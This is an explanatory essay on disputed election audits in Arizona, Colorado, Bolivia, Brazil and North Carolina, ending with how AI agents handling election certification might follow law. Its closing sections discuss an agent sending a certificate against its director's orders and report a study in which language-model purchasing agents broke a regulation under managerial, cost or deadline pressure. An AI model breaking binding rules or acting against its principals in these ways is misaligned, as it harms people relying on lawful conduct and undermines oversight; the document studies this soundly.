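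In September the firm reported 99 more votes for Biden than the official count and 261 fewer for Trump. But it also questioned tens of thousands of ballots, claiming, for example, that 23,344 people had voted by post from an address they had left. Cyber Ninjas had compared voters with a commercial address database. The county replied that such matches confuse people with similar details, and that students, military families and others may lawfully vote while living elsewhere. In January 2022 the county, whose governing board had a Republican majority, published a point-by-point rebuttal and said it had found fewer than 100 questionable ballots among the 2.1 million. Later that year the Republican attorney general's office investigated the firm's claim that 282 dead people had voted, and found that only one had been dead at the time of the election.

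The review's defenders have a reasonable case. A court had upheld the Senate's authority, many voters doubted the result, and Fann said the purpose was to answer their questions and improve the law, not to reverse the election. The county's routine hand count was small and had no risk limit, while the review covered every ballot. The county resisted parts of the subpoena, and the attorney general found that its refusal to hand over its routers broke state law. Defenders can also cite the review's finding of more votes for Biden, which its donors cannot have wanted, as evidence of its independence.

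But the review's agreement with the official total does not make its methods reliable. If Cyber Ninjas had found that Trump won by 360 votes, nobody could have told whether the county or the firm had made the mistake. Fann herself ordered a separate machine count of the number of ballots to check the firm's work. The review's close match with the official result is modest extra evidence that the county counted correctly, but a different result would have been very weak evidence that the county was wrong.

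### What separates an audit from a search for errors

Five features separate a sound audit from the Maricopa review, though some of them matter only if the auditors take a sample.

| | Colorado, 2026 primary | Georgia, 2020 hand tally | Arizona Senate review, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules fixed beforehand | Yes, with a published risk limit | Mostly; the state chose a full count after the election but before counting began | No, the rules changed during the count |
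| Random sampling | Public dice roll | Not needed, since workers counted every ballot | Not needed, for the same reason |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the sample meets the 3% limit, or count everything | Stop when workers have counted every ballot | The count had an end, but the wider inquiry did not |
| Custody | County officials and election judges from both parties | County officials, with monitors from both parties | A private contractor working for the Senate's Republican majority |
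| Legal effect | Counties audit before they certify | Counties corrected their totals before certification | None |

Anyone who examines enough records of a large election will find irregularities. Rules fixed beforehand, including a rule for when to stop, keep auditors from searching until they find something they like. When the parties share custody of the paper records, each has a reason to believe that the other did not tamper with them.

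Officials know what to do with an audit's result when the law defines its effect. Colorado's county boards cannot certify until the secretary of state authorises them to, according to Adams County's *June 30, 2026 Primary Election Canvass* (2026). The state's 2026 timetable gave counties from 13 to 15 July for the audit and until 22 July to certify. An AI agent preparing a certificate in Colorado could check whether the audit was complete and whether the authorisation had arrived. By contrast, the director's memo in the imagined county does not specify what the inspectors would look for or what finding would allow the county to certify.

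### El Paso County

Candice Stutzriem, the Republican on the three-member canvass board in El Paso County, Colorado, withheld her approval of the June 2026 primary despite a clean audit. The secretary of state's office confirmed her refusal to The Colorado Sun, along with refusals in Arapahoe, Douglas and Jefferson counties.

The details come from News from Underground's *El Paso County, CO Board Member Refuses to Certify Primary Election*, a newsletter whose author had read the county's canvass documents. Voters cast 165,793 ballots, nearly all by post, and the audit found no discrepancies in the races it covered. Official records support parts of this second-hand account. El Paso County's *Election Summary Report* (2026) showed 163,611 ballot cards on the evening after election day, and the Colorado Secretary of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2026) reported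 that the audit had confirmed the primary's results across the state.

Stutzriem wrote on the certificate, "Compliance with CRS 1-10-101.5 provides insufficient grounds to certify this election." That section of Colorado law requires the board to check that officials did not count more votes than there were ballots, or accept more ballots than there were eligible voters, and then to certify the totals. She appears to have thought that the board had made these checks but that the law required too little.

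That view has some merit. Matching totals cannot show who filled in a postal ballot, and the audit did not test whether staff were right to reject 4,908 postal ballots. But Stutzriem did not publicly make either point, and she had not replied to the newsletter's author when he published.

In 2024, after the secretary of state's office accidentally left passwords for voting equipment online, she had told fellow Republicans that the leak was the best reason to decertify an election they would see in their lifetimes, according to Real Vail's *Eagle County canvass board member joins others voting not to certify* (2024). The leak was a serious lapse, but a risk-limiting audit can deal with that kind of problem. Someone with the passwords might have changed how a scanner counted, but could not have used them to change the marks on the paper, so comparing the paper with the scanner's count would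 very probably have exposed any change large enough to alter an outcome.

El Paso's board has also found a real mistake. After the November 2025 election, a member noticed that figures on the state's website did not match the county's certified reports, according to Schumann's *The numbers didn't match*. The error was in the state's reporting file, not the count, and the state could correct it without anyone withholding a result.

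In June 2026 Stutzriem identified no mismatch of that kind. She objected to the law, which only the legislature could change, and neither a larger sample nor a later deadline would have resolved her objection. The rest of the board certified the primary. Robinson reported that Republicans in El Paso and five other counties also refused to approve the November results, which the board had certified by 24 November.

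## What happened when audits were disputed in Bolivia and Brazil?

El Paso County's mismatched figures needed only a correction. In contrast, the losing sides in the presidential elections in Bolivia in 2019 and Brazil in 2022 pointed to something odd in the electronic records and wanted the authorities to throw out votes. Bolivia's president resigned three weeks after the election, and the country later voted again. Brazil's electoral court dismissed the complaint in a day and fined the party behind it.

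### Bolivia's ten-point rule and the interrupted count

A Bolivian presidential candidate wins in the first round with more than half the vote, or with at least 40% and a lead of more than ten points. Otherwise the top two candidates meet in a runoff. In the election of 20 October 2019, Evo Morales sought a fourth consecutive term. Voters had refused to lift the term limit in a 2016 referendum, but the Constitutional Court let him run by ruling that the constitution's own limit was unconstitutional. In a poll before the election, 68% of Bolivians said they feared fraud.

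In Bolivia, poll workers at each polling station count paper ballots and write the totals on a tally sheet, which is used in two counts. For the quick preliminary count, an operator photographs the sheet and sends the photo through a phone app. The official count is slower, uses the physical sheets, and is the only one with legal force.

On election night, with 83.8% of the preliminary count complete, the electoral tribunal announced that Morales led Carlos Mesa by 7.87 points, which meant a runoff. It then stopped the preliminary count. When it resumed publishing the next evening, Morales's lead was almost ten points, and 20 minutes later it was more than ten. The official result gave him 47.08% to Mesa's 36.51%, a lead of 10.57 points, according to the European Union's *Election Expert Mission Bolivia 2019 Final Report*.

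Bolivians had good reason to be suspicious when the tribunal stopped the early count. The tribunal gave contradictory reasons: it wanted to avoid confusion with the official count, it had always planned to stop at 80%, or it had technical problems. Its vice-president resigned over the decision. Two independent quick counts had put Morales ahead by only 4.5 and 5.3 points, though they could share the early count's bias if remote stations reported late. Morales had said on election night that the remaining rural votes would be his.

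### The claim of a late surge

On 21 October, observers in Bolivia from the Organization of American States (OAS), a regional body, expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change in the trend. Two days later, the OAS said a runoff would be the best option. The government then invited the OAS to audit the count, and the foreign minister said the findings would be binding. OAS's *Electoral integrity analysis* (2019) records that the agreements, signed on 30 October, covered the official count, the tally sheets and the statistics. The auditors therefore worked for an organisation that had already publicly favoured a runoff.

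On 10 November the OAS's secretary general said the results should be annulled. In its final report, published in December, the OAS claimed that Morales owed his first-round victory to a "massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5% of the vote count".

Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, tested this claim by working out what an honest count would have looked like and then rerunning the OAS's calculations. In Bolivia, officials choose poll workers at random from the voters registered at each station, so stations with less-educated voters tend to have less-educated poll workers, who take slightly longer to finish. Less-educated voters also favoured Morales. Small delays mattered because 97% of stations reported between 4:30 p.m. and 9 p.m. At the busiest time, a ten-minute delay could move a station from the 36th percentile to the 46th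 in the reporting order. Morales's average margin rose from near zero to about 40 points during the evening, but the rise flattened considerably once the researchers accounted for education, region and how rural each area was.

An honest count could also produce a sudden jump in Morales's share. Central staff picked sheets to check at random from the photographs that had arrived. Suppose his share rises steadily from 10% on the first of 100 sheets to 60% on the last. Staff check the first 50 in order, fall behind, and check the rest at random. His share is about 35% on the 50th sheet they check, but it averages about 47% on the sheets after that. In the actual count, staff paused overnight, and the data show a jump at that point.

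The OAS had placed its jump slightly earlier, when 95% of the checked votes were in. Idrobo and colleagues traced it to the way the OAS drew a smooth line through the data, estimating each point by averaging the results near it. Where a trend is rising, an average taken just before a cutoff is too low, because it includes only earlier results, and an average taken just after the cutoff is too high. The two ends of the line then fail to meet, even when the data contain no jump. When the researchers fitted short sloping lines instead, the jump disappeared. The OAS had also left out the 4.4% of sheets that staff never checked in the preliminary count, though it reported including them.

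A second OAS graph, of the official count, showed a "striking upward trend" at the end. Its makers had sorted the times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. came right after 7:01 a.m. Sorting the times correctly removed the trend. The error came to light after the OAS's replication files became public in response to an earlier draft of the paper.

The formal test estimated a jump of 2.7 points in Morales's share at the 95% mark, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3. The researchers therefore found no good evidence of a jump, but their test was not precise enough to exclude a decisive one. A seven-point jump that lasted through the final 5% of votes and came entirely from Mesa would have added about 0.7 points to Morales's lead, and he cleared the threshold by only 0.57 points. Idrobo and colleagues say they have not shown that there was no fraud, only that the pattern can be explained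 without it.

Other researchers disagreed about the late vote. The economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover noted that Morales did better at stations that reported after the halt than at earlier ones in the same precinct, and called this a statistically significant case of fraud. Idrobo and colleagues replied that the gap between stations in the same precinct had been widening gradually all evening. In *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024), Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez rejected a later version of the argument, partly because the groups it compared were already converging before the halt. Mebane (2019), a political scientist at the University of Michigan, used a separate model to estimate how many votes a party gained by fraud from abstainers and opponents. He concluded that the fraudulent votes had not decided the result.

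### Servers and tally sheets

The OAS also had findings that did not depend on the late vote. Its final report alleged "malicious manipulation" and the use of a hidden server, according to DW's *'Overwhelming' evidence of Bolivia vote rigging* (2019). The report's analysis of the computer systems concluded that the auditors could not "guarantee the integrity of the data", as quoted in CEPR's *Preliminary Analysis of the Findings of the Final Report*. CEPR, the Center for Economic and Policy Research, is a Washington think tank that has been the audit's most persistent critic. An insecure server gives someone the opportunity to change totals but isn't evidence that anyone did, and anyone could compare the totals with photographs of the tally sheets online.

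The findings on the sheets themselves are more serious. The auditors examined 333 sheets and found irregularities in 23% of them, such as forged signatures or one Morales party delegate filling in every sheet at a voting centre. That rate can't be projected onto the country, because the auditors picked those sheets for looking suspicious. In another sample, 38% of the sheets from Argentina, where many Bolivians live, showed more votes than registered voters. CEPR also objected that the OAS had compared only 894 of the 2,863 sampled sheets with the original materials and had not explained why it chose those.

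According to CEPR, the OAS responded to criticism of its statistics by saying that critics had neglected the faulty sheets and the hidden servers. CEPR then published an 82-page response. The OAS's reply is a fair defence of the audit's other findings, but not of the claim about the surge.

The European Union's two experts independently found evidence supporting the complaint about the sheets. They saw some with no signatures or no results, and others where staff had added votes for Morales's party while compiling the totals. By law, officials should have annulled many of these sheets and repeated the vote at those stations two weeks later. The tribunal annulled none of them, and it reversed the only four annulments that a regional office had made. Morales cleared the ten-point threshold by roughly the number of votes cast at 200 average stations, out of more than 34,000, so faulty sheets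 at that many stations could have mattered if they favoured him. Repeating the vote at the affected stations would have been a much smaller remedy than a new national election, although the law did not allow repeat votes abroad.

Bolivia had paper ballots, but its law did not allow recounts, so the ballots could not settle the dispute. Protesters had also set fire to election offices in several cities. In Potosí the fire destroyed more than 200 tally sheets, and officials used photographs of them instead, which the law did not permit. The auditors could not safely visit four of the nine departments.

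### Morales's resignation and the new election

Morales agreed to a new election on 10 November, hours after the OAS announced its preliminary findings. Crowds returned to the streets, ministers resigned, and the head of the armed forces publicly suggested that he step down. He resigned that afternoon, left for Mexico and said he was the victim of a coup. The OAS's secretary general said the electoral fraud was the coup. The audit gave Morales's opponents a powerful argument, but losing the army and police ended his presidency.

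The officials next in line had also resigned. On 12 November Jeanine Áñez, an opposition senator, became interim president with the Constitutional Court's approval. Morales's party argued that his resignation could not take effect until the legislature accepted it. By 20 November at least 25 people had died in the protests, and police had arrested dozens of election officials.

The pandemic delayed the new election until October 2020. Luis Arce, the candidate of Morales's party, won outright with about 55% of the vote. His victory shows that the party still had wide support, but it is weak evidence about the 2019 count, because Arce was a different candidate and voters were also judging a year of interim government.

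### Brazil's missing log numbers

Brazilians vote on electronic machines that keep no paper ballots. When voting ends, each machine prints a sheet of its totals, and staff post a copy at the polling place. On 30 October 2022 President Jair Bolsonaro lost a runoff to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by 49.1% to 50.9%. On 22 November his Liberal Party asked the electoral court to invalidate the votes from 279,383 machines, about 59% of those used in the runoff. These were all the machines older than the 2020 model. Without those votes, Bolsonaro would have won with 51.05%.

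The party's auditors had found that the older machines did not record their individual identification numbers in their internal logs. The fault was real and previously unknown, according to Biller and Bridi (2022) in *Bolsonaro contests Brazil election results, demands votes be annulled*. The party's lawyer, Marcelo Bessa, acknowledged that the fault "does not mean that there was fraud", as The Vibes reported in *Bolsonaro backers seek votes annulment to give him Brazil win*, but he argued that nobody could be certain the machines were credible.

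The court's technical staff explained in *Resposta Técnica ao Requerimento do Partido Liberal* (2022) how to identify a machine without that number. Before an election, staff load each machine at a public ceremony, which generates a code from the machine's number, its polling section, the time and a random number. The code appears in both the log and the file of vote totals. The totals file also contains the machine's correct number, so anyone can download both files and match them. Each machine also signs its files with its own digital key. The staff were defending their own system, but two outside specialists agreed with them, including Diego Aranha, who has taken part in security tests of the machines.

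The party also complained that voters' names appeared in some logs. The staff answered that these entries were messages that had failed to display on the poll worker's screen and had no link to any vote. Finally, the party found it suspicious that Lula had done better on the older machines. But election offices had mostly sent the new machines to particular municipalities for logistical reasons, so the two groups of machines had served different voters.

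### Why the petition covered only the runoff

Voters had used the same machines in the first round on 2 October, when the Liberal Party won 99 seats in the lower house. Alexandre de Moraes, the electoral court's president, gave the party 24 hours to extend its petition to that round. Bessa called this "hasty" because thousands of candidates would have to join the case, according to The Brazilian Report (2022). The party proposed that the court inspect the runoff first and then decide what the findings meant for both rounds. It also said it had found no problems in the first round, according to Primicias' *Partido de Jair Bolsonaro deberá pagar millonaria multa*.

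Bessa's practical point has some merit, since those candidates would have had a right to be heard. But any problem caused by a missing log number would have affected both rounds. The party also hadn't challenged the runoffs for governor, which used the same machines. Like Eastman's plan, the proposal would have discarded a block of votes and declared a winner from the rest.

In *Petição Cível Nº 0601958-94.2022.6.00.0000* (Moraes, 2022), the judge rejected the Liberal Party's petition on 23 November because it left out the first round and offered no sign of irregularities to justify a special inspection. He fined the party's coalition R$22.99 million for litigating in bad faith, which was 2% of the cost of replacing every machine it had challenged. He also froze its public funding until it paid and referred the party's president and the head of its audit for investigation. Congresso em Foco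 reported that two other parties in the coalition said nobody had consulted them, and that the Liberal Party had to pay alone.

The party appealed the fine but not the rejection, and on 15 December the full court upheld the fine unanimously (Melo, 2022, *Brazil electoral court upholds BRL 22.9 mi fine on Liberal Party*). Protesters were already blocking roads, and a large fine discourages petitions designed to stir up unrest, but it might also discourage a party that had found a real fault. In his vote on the appeal, Moraes added that the right to petition does not cover spreading ideas contrary to the constitutional order. He didn't need that much broader claim, because the petition had failed on its facts.

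### The armed forces and the rulings against Bolsonaro

The armed forces had already compared the printed totals with the court's published figures for 442 machines in the first round and 501 in the runoff, and found no mismatches, according to Congresso em Foco's *Relatório das Forças Armadas atesta que não houve fraudes nas eleições*. The day after submitting the report, the Defence Ministry said it had not excluded the possibility of fraud either, as Brasil de Fato reported. No inspection could exclude every possible fraud. The federal prosecutors' office saw nothing in the report that justified an investigation, according to GEDES's *Informe Brasil 42 2022* (2022), a digest of Brazilian press coverage.

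However, the military's check showed only that the court had copied the machines' totals correctly. If a machine had recorded a vote wrongly, its printed sheet would have repeated the mistake. Brazil's machines therefore lack software independence, and they produce no paper ballots for a risk-limiting audit. This is a reasonable criticism, but the petition's complaint about log numbers was unrelated to it.

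Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside army headquarters with his backing, according to the observer group Transparência Eleitoral Brasil. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, a crowd stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

Courts later ruled against Bolsonaro in matters beyond the petition. In June 2023 the electoral court voted five to two to bar him from office until 2030 because he had attacked the voting system at a meeting with foreign ambassadors in July 2022. A Supreme Court panel also upheld a R$20,000 fine over the same meeting, according to Rede Onda Digital's *STF confirma multa de R$ 20 mil a Bolsonaro*. In September 2025 another panel voted four to one to convict him of attempting a coup, and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, argued that the Supreme Court had no jurisdiction. Critics also object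 that Moraes led the case even though prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill him. That is a serious objection to the criminal trial, but it doesn't make the log fault any more significant.

### When an anomaly would justify annulment

| | Bolivia: late surge | Bolivia: servers and tally sheets | Brazil: log numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the anomaly real? | Morales's lead did grow, but the OAS's sudden jump came from errors in its analysis | Yes | Yes |
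| Did it affect votes? | No good evidence that it did | Probably at some stations, but nobody agreed how many | No |
| Who had authority to decide? | The electoral tribunal, until the government agreed to accept the OAS's findings | The same | The electoral court |
| How fast? | The OAS called for annulment after 21 days; Idrobo and colleagues posted their reanalysis about eight months later | The OAS called for annulment after 21 days | One day to reject the petition; 23 days to the appeal ruling |

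An anomaly helps officials decide where to look, but the Brazilian fault shows why it isn't enough by itself to annul an election. When officials checked the other identifiers, they could trace the machines, and there was nothing left to correct.

An anomaly would justify annulment only if officials could not establish how people had voted at enough stations to change the outcome, a recount or repeat vote at those stations was impossible or inadequate, and a body with legal authority made that finding. Bolivia's faulty sheets came closest to meeting this standard. The auditors could argue that nobody could reconstruct the true result, since the law forbade recounts and fire had destroyed some records. But if lost records were enough to annul an election, a losing side could get a new one by burning down an election office. Officials should therefore use any surviving copies first and repeat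 the vote only where they have none.

Moraes's order to include the first round also suggests a useful test for other complaints. A defect in a voting machine normally affects every race on it, so a party that wants to discard only the race it lost should have to explain why the other results are sound.

Software that reads every log in full will probably find more faults like Brazil's than people do. An AI agent that finds one should report whether other records still identify the machine and whether its totals match the printed sheet, because without that information a list of 279,383 faulty machines would look like evidence of fraud.

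## Should an AI agent apply fixed rules or judge the law?

Brazil's electoral court had the records and the authority to reject the Liberal Party's petition. An AI agent that prepares a county's certificate would have some of the records but no authority to settle a legal dispute. But if someone gave it a legal argument for changing or withholding a result, it would still have to act on some view of the law. Its designers could set that view in advance as fixed rules, let the agent reason about the law for itself, or have it predict what a court would decide.

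### Loyalty within the law

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that an AI agent should serve its principal faithfully but refuse to break the law on the principal's behalf. They want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents without granting them rights, and to keep an agent out of sensitive government work until someone has shown that it reliably obeys the law. An agent without this restraint, which they call an "AI henchman", would break the law whenever the benefit outweighed the risk of getting its principal into trouble.

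They argue in part that punishment after the fact restrains an AI agent less than an official. An official who carries out an illegal order may go to prison or face a lawsuit, so she has a reason of her own to refuse, but software can't be jailed. An AI henchman would care about liability only on its principal's behalf, and principals in government often have immunity.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently harms the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages, even if it is immune from being sued directly. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because the statute covers only a "person". Since no warden would be liable, the state would have no damages to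 pay on anyone's behalf.

More than 40 scholars discussed the idea in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about how well liability would work for private companies, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than human ones. This agreement is modest evidence, because O'Keefe directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, which hosted the workshop.

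The officials who refused to change the 2020 results did not cite a fear of prosecution, so an AI agent's lack of that fear may matter less in elections than in prisons. But an agent that only serves its principal would also lack an oath and a conscience, and its designers would have to supply something in their place.

They would also have to decide which laws the agent must follow. O'Keefe and colleagues mention core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and doubt that an agent should have to obey every law. In most states, however, the ordinary election code sets a county's deadline for certifying. An agent that followed only the core laws might refuse to forge a certificate but agree to send a genuine one a week late.

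### How the agent would decide what the law is

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI agent should apply fixed rules or judge the law itself. They worry that an agent relying on its own reading of statutes and cases might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions", and that its readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. John Eastman's memos show how an agent could reach such a conclusion. The memos combined several steps, each arguable on its own, into a plan for the vice president to choose the winner, and an agent that accepted each step could end up endorsing that plan. An agent might also find that the law gives no clear answer.

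Predicting a court's decision would tie the agent to a human institution that already has the authority to settle such disputes. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, so there may be no decision to predict. The agent would also have to ignore ways of influencing the outcome, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or counting on a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to federal judges applying state law, who must predict how the state's highest court would rule but may not consider whether one of its justices is easy to bribe. A judge's party is a harder case, because considering it might make the prediction more accurate but a worse guide to what the law requires.

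Earlier scholars expected programmers to translate laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI systems can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. They are probably right that code would be too rigid for most of the law. But certification is unusually well suited to code, because the law specifies who must certify and by what date.

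Another open question is whether an agent may reject the executive's interpretation of the law. The president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If Congress required federal agencies to use law-following AI, an agent might refuse to act on one of these interpretations, and a court might hold that the requirement intruded on the president's authority. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, think there are good arguments against that objection, but want them to be "airtight" because the current Supreme Court is receptive to broad claims of executive power.

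If Donald Trump had signed the draft order of December 2020 to seize voting machines, and government lawyers had approved it, an AI agent working for the federal government and told to plan the seizure would have had to choose between that approval and the statutes. A county's AI agent would have an easier choice because the president's interpretations of the law bind federal employees, not county officials. The county is more likely to face a state election board with real rulemaking power, as in Georgia.

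### Griffin v. Riggs

In North Carolina, the instructions came from courts that disagreed with each other. Allison Riggs, a Democrat, defended her seat on the state Supreme Court in November 2024 against Jefferson Griffin, a Republican judge on the state's Court of Appeals. WFDD, a public radio station, reported that she led by 734 votes after two recounts. Voters had cast more than 5.5 million ballots, according to Carolina Journal's *Federal judge rules for Riggs*.

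Griffin asked the State Board of Elections to remove the votes of three groups. North Carolina numbers its early and absentee ballots, so officials can find a particular voter's ballot and take it out of the count.

The largest group was more than 60,000 voters whose registrations lacked a driver's licence number or the last digits of a Social Security number. State law had required one or the other since 2004, but the board's form had not made that clear. The board admitted the fault in 2023 and changed the form, but did not correct the old registrations.

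The second group was military and overseas voters who had not sent photo identification. The board had told them they did not need to. Griffin challenged more than 5,000 of them in six Democratic-leaning counties, according to Mother Jones (2025). The third was several hundred "never residents", people who had never lived in North Carolina and were typically the adult children of North Carolinians living abroad. A 2011 state law let them vote, and they had done so in more than 40 elections.

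The board dismissed the protests, and a trial judge upheld its decision. Meanwhile the state Supreme Court, with Riggs recused, ordered the board not to certify the result, as Courthouse News reported. On 4 April 2025 the North Carolina Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge in *Griffin v. North Carolina State Board of Elections* (2025). It told the board to discard the never residents' votes and to give the other two groups 15 business days to fix their records or lose their votes.

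Three days later the North Carolina Supreme Court paused that ruling, and on 11 April it restored the 60,000 votes. Its decision, *Griffin v. State Board of Elections* (2025), relied on cases going back to 1897, which hold that an eligible voter does not lose a vote because an official mishandled the registration. These voters had also proved their identity when they voted. But the justices left the decision against the never residents in place and gave the overseas voters 30 days to send identification. They reasoned that counting unlawful votes harms lawful voters.

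Riggs then went to federal court. On 12 April Judge Richard Myers, a Trump appointee, told the board to proceed with the state courts' orders while he considered her case, according to Democracy Docket. On 5 May he ruled for her. The U.S. District Court (2025) for the Eastern District of North Carolina held that cancelling the overseas votes after they were cast violated those voters' right to due process. It also held that requiring only some of them to send identification violated equal protection, because a voter in Guilford County would have had to do more to keep her vote than her neighbour in Randolph County.

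The never residents had no chance to contest the decision. The U.S. District Court (2025) noted that some of them might have ticked the box on the form by mistake. Myers ordered the board to certify the result using "the tally at the completion of the canvassing period", according to Fox News, and paused his order for seven days to allow an appeal. Griffin conceded two days later. Dhillon Law Group (2025), a law firm, counted six rulings and found that each candidate had won three.

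Griffin made an argument that many lawyers would recognise, that the state courts had not changed the law but only clarified statutes the board had failed to follow. The North Carolina Democratic Party (2025) replied that the board had followed the 2011 statute exactly as written, and that a later ruling against the statute did not alter that. Myers held that the U.S. Constitution prevented the board from applying the state courts' reading to votes already cast, but he did not overrule that reading as a matter of state law. In June 2026 a state judge relied on it in ruling that never residents could not vote in federal elections either, according to NewsBusters' *Judge Foils Dems’ Bid to Allow ‘Never Residents’ to Vote in NC* (2026), a partisan account.

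### Four instructions under three designs

Suppose that a state writes these rules for an election agent:

- Transmit only electors whom the state's executive has certified.
- Send the county's certificate by the date in the election code unless a court orders otherwise.
- Give nobody access to equipment without permission from the state or a court.
- Remove a ballot from the count only under a court order in force, keep the ballot, and do not treat the result as final while an appeal is open.

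The table compares them with an agent that judges the law and one that predicts a court's decision.

| Instruction | Fixed rules | Agent's own legal judgment | Prediction of a court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmit electors the state has not appointed | Refuses, because the executive has not certified them | Probably refuses, but could send them if Eastman's reading persuaded it | Refuses if it expects a ruling; has no answer if it expects courts to stay out |
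| Withhold certification under a state board rule in force | Certifies by the date in the code | Could find the rule valid or invalid; should still certify if it sees that the rule left the deadline alone | In Georgia in 2024, might well have expected courts to uphold the rule, but also to enforce the deadline |
| Hand equipment to a private reviewer on a clerk's order | Refuses without permission from the state or a court | Might accept the clerk's claim that she is preserving records | Probably refuses, but would be unsure where county officials have some legal power over the machines |
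| Discard ballots under a court ruling later reversed or blocked | Follows the order in force and keeps the ballots | Might remove ballots before any court order, or refuse after one | Has to guess what several courts will do, and might act on the guess instead of the order |

The fixed rules do well here partly because they were written after these disputes, and a state might not have written all of them beforehand. It could have taken the rule on electors from the Electoral Count Act and the rule on certification from its own election code. The rule on equipment is more doubtful, because Pennsylvania barred outside inspections only after Fulton County had allowed one. A list written for that county in 2020 might have permitted such an inspection.

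The rule on ballots is the hardest to write. It has to refer to the orders in force against the board, including any delay a judge attaches to them. A person or a program can read these from the court docket without deciding who was right. A simpler rule, "follow the highest court that has ruled", would have failed in North Carolina. A federal trial judge does not rank above a state supreme court and must follow its rulings on state law. But he can order state officials not to violate the U.S. Constitution, so from 5 May the board had to prepare to follow his order.

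The agent would do worst in that dispute by relying on its own judgment. If it had agreed with Griffin about photo identification, it could have removed overseas votes in November, before any court had ordered it to. If it had agreed with Riggs, it could have defied the state Supreme Court in April, and Myers's later ruling would not have made that refusal lawful at the time. Predicting how courts will rule adds little once a court has ruled, but is more useful before anyone has sued, as in the Pennsylvania inspection.

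Fixed rules also have a weakness that the table does not show: somebody controls the list. In Georgia, the State Election Board could have added its "reasonable inquiry" to any list it was allowed to edit. Copying the rules from statutes would make this harder, since a board cannot amend a statute. An agent can also follow a rule correctly with the wrong data. In Lucas County, Ohio, an agent would have certified on time without the votes from 2,567 ballots. Legal and factual judgment would still help an agent notice a problem and tell a person about it, even if the agent could not use that judgment to transmit or discard anything.

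### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic mostly favours judgment, but the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also contains a short list of absolute prohibitions. One forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. For lesser attempts to gain power, Anthropic asks the model to consider whether the process is widely recognised as fair or involves fraud, coercion or getting round legal limits, whether the power remains subject to checks, and whether people are acting openly. Like O'Keefe and colleagues, Anthropic reasons that people who seize power have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that AI that replaced those soldiers and officials could remove a check on abuse. It wants the model to refuse to help with illegitimate attempts to gain power, even if Anthropic makes the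 request.

The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec commit the company not to let its models be used to erode participation in civic processes. They also require the models to comply with applicable laws, and neither business customers nor users can override this requirement. But OpenAI bars its models from taking it upon themselves to enforce the law, for example by whistleblowing.

Neither document covers anything as specific as a county certificate. Delaying one for a few days is not an extreme seizure of control, so Anthropic's absolute prohibition probably would not apply, and the model would have to weigh the circumstances. The director's openness might count in her favour, although the legal deadline is the same whether the delay is open or secret.

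Refusing an illegal order can conflict with OpenAI's limit on enforcement when the order is to do nothing. An agent told to transmit a false slate of electors can refuse by not acting. The imagined county director, however, has told her agent not to act, so it could refuse only by sending the certificate against her instructions. That looks much more like enforcing the law than declining to break it. An explicit rule would help here, because the county could authorise the agent in advance to transmit the certificate by the statutory date, before anyone had a reason to object.

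### Do models keep a rule when given a reason to break it?

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve language models as a company's purchasing agent. Each model received a request for toner cartridges and a list of five suppliers. Its instructions included a state regulation about environmentally certified suppliers, which applied to purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, delivered sooner and offered better quality. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the fine for breaking it and the pressure on the agent, and ran each request 25 times.

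When the rule was worded as a requirement and no fine was mentioned, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. Adding a small, unlikely fine made some of them less compliant. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, apparently because the expected fine was lower than the cost of complying. Across all the wordings and fines, each model's compliance was between 43.5% and 89.5%.

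The researchers then gave the agents reasons to make an exception. When a manager authorised employees to use any supplier, compliance was zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy that put cost first cut compliance to between 0% and 4% in five models. A deadline reduced compliance the most. With a small fine and no instruction to put the law first, every model complied at most 9% of the time.

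A user who openly claimed the right to decide had less influence on some models. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, still complied 67% of the time after a user said, "I know what the regulation says, I'm making the call". The agents did better when instructed to follow the law whatever the user asked, but under deadline pressure only Qwen 3.5 returned to 100%, and the other models reached 45% at most.

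The figures for managers, boards and deadlines slightly overstate the problem. They come from a milder wording, which mentioned that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases but didn't order anyone to comply, so an agent could reasonably have wondered how binding the regulation was. Each result also rests on at most 25 answers, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The tests didn't include any Anthropic models or any of the strongest systems of late 2026, and they didn't cover a lawyer's memo or an election.

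Even so, the pressures resemble those on election staff. A manager's authorisation is close to the clerk's permission in Mesa County, and the election equivalent of "the inspector's flight leaves in an hour" would be a deadline. Okamoto and colleagues recommend wording rules as commands, and leaving out the penalties if a model treats a fine as a price. They conclude that prompts are not enough and that rushed requests should go to a human reviewer.

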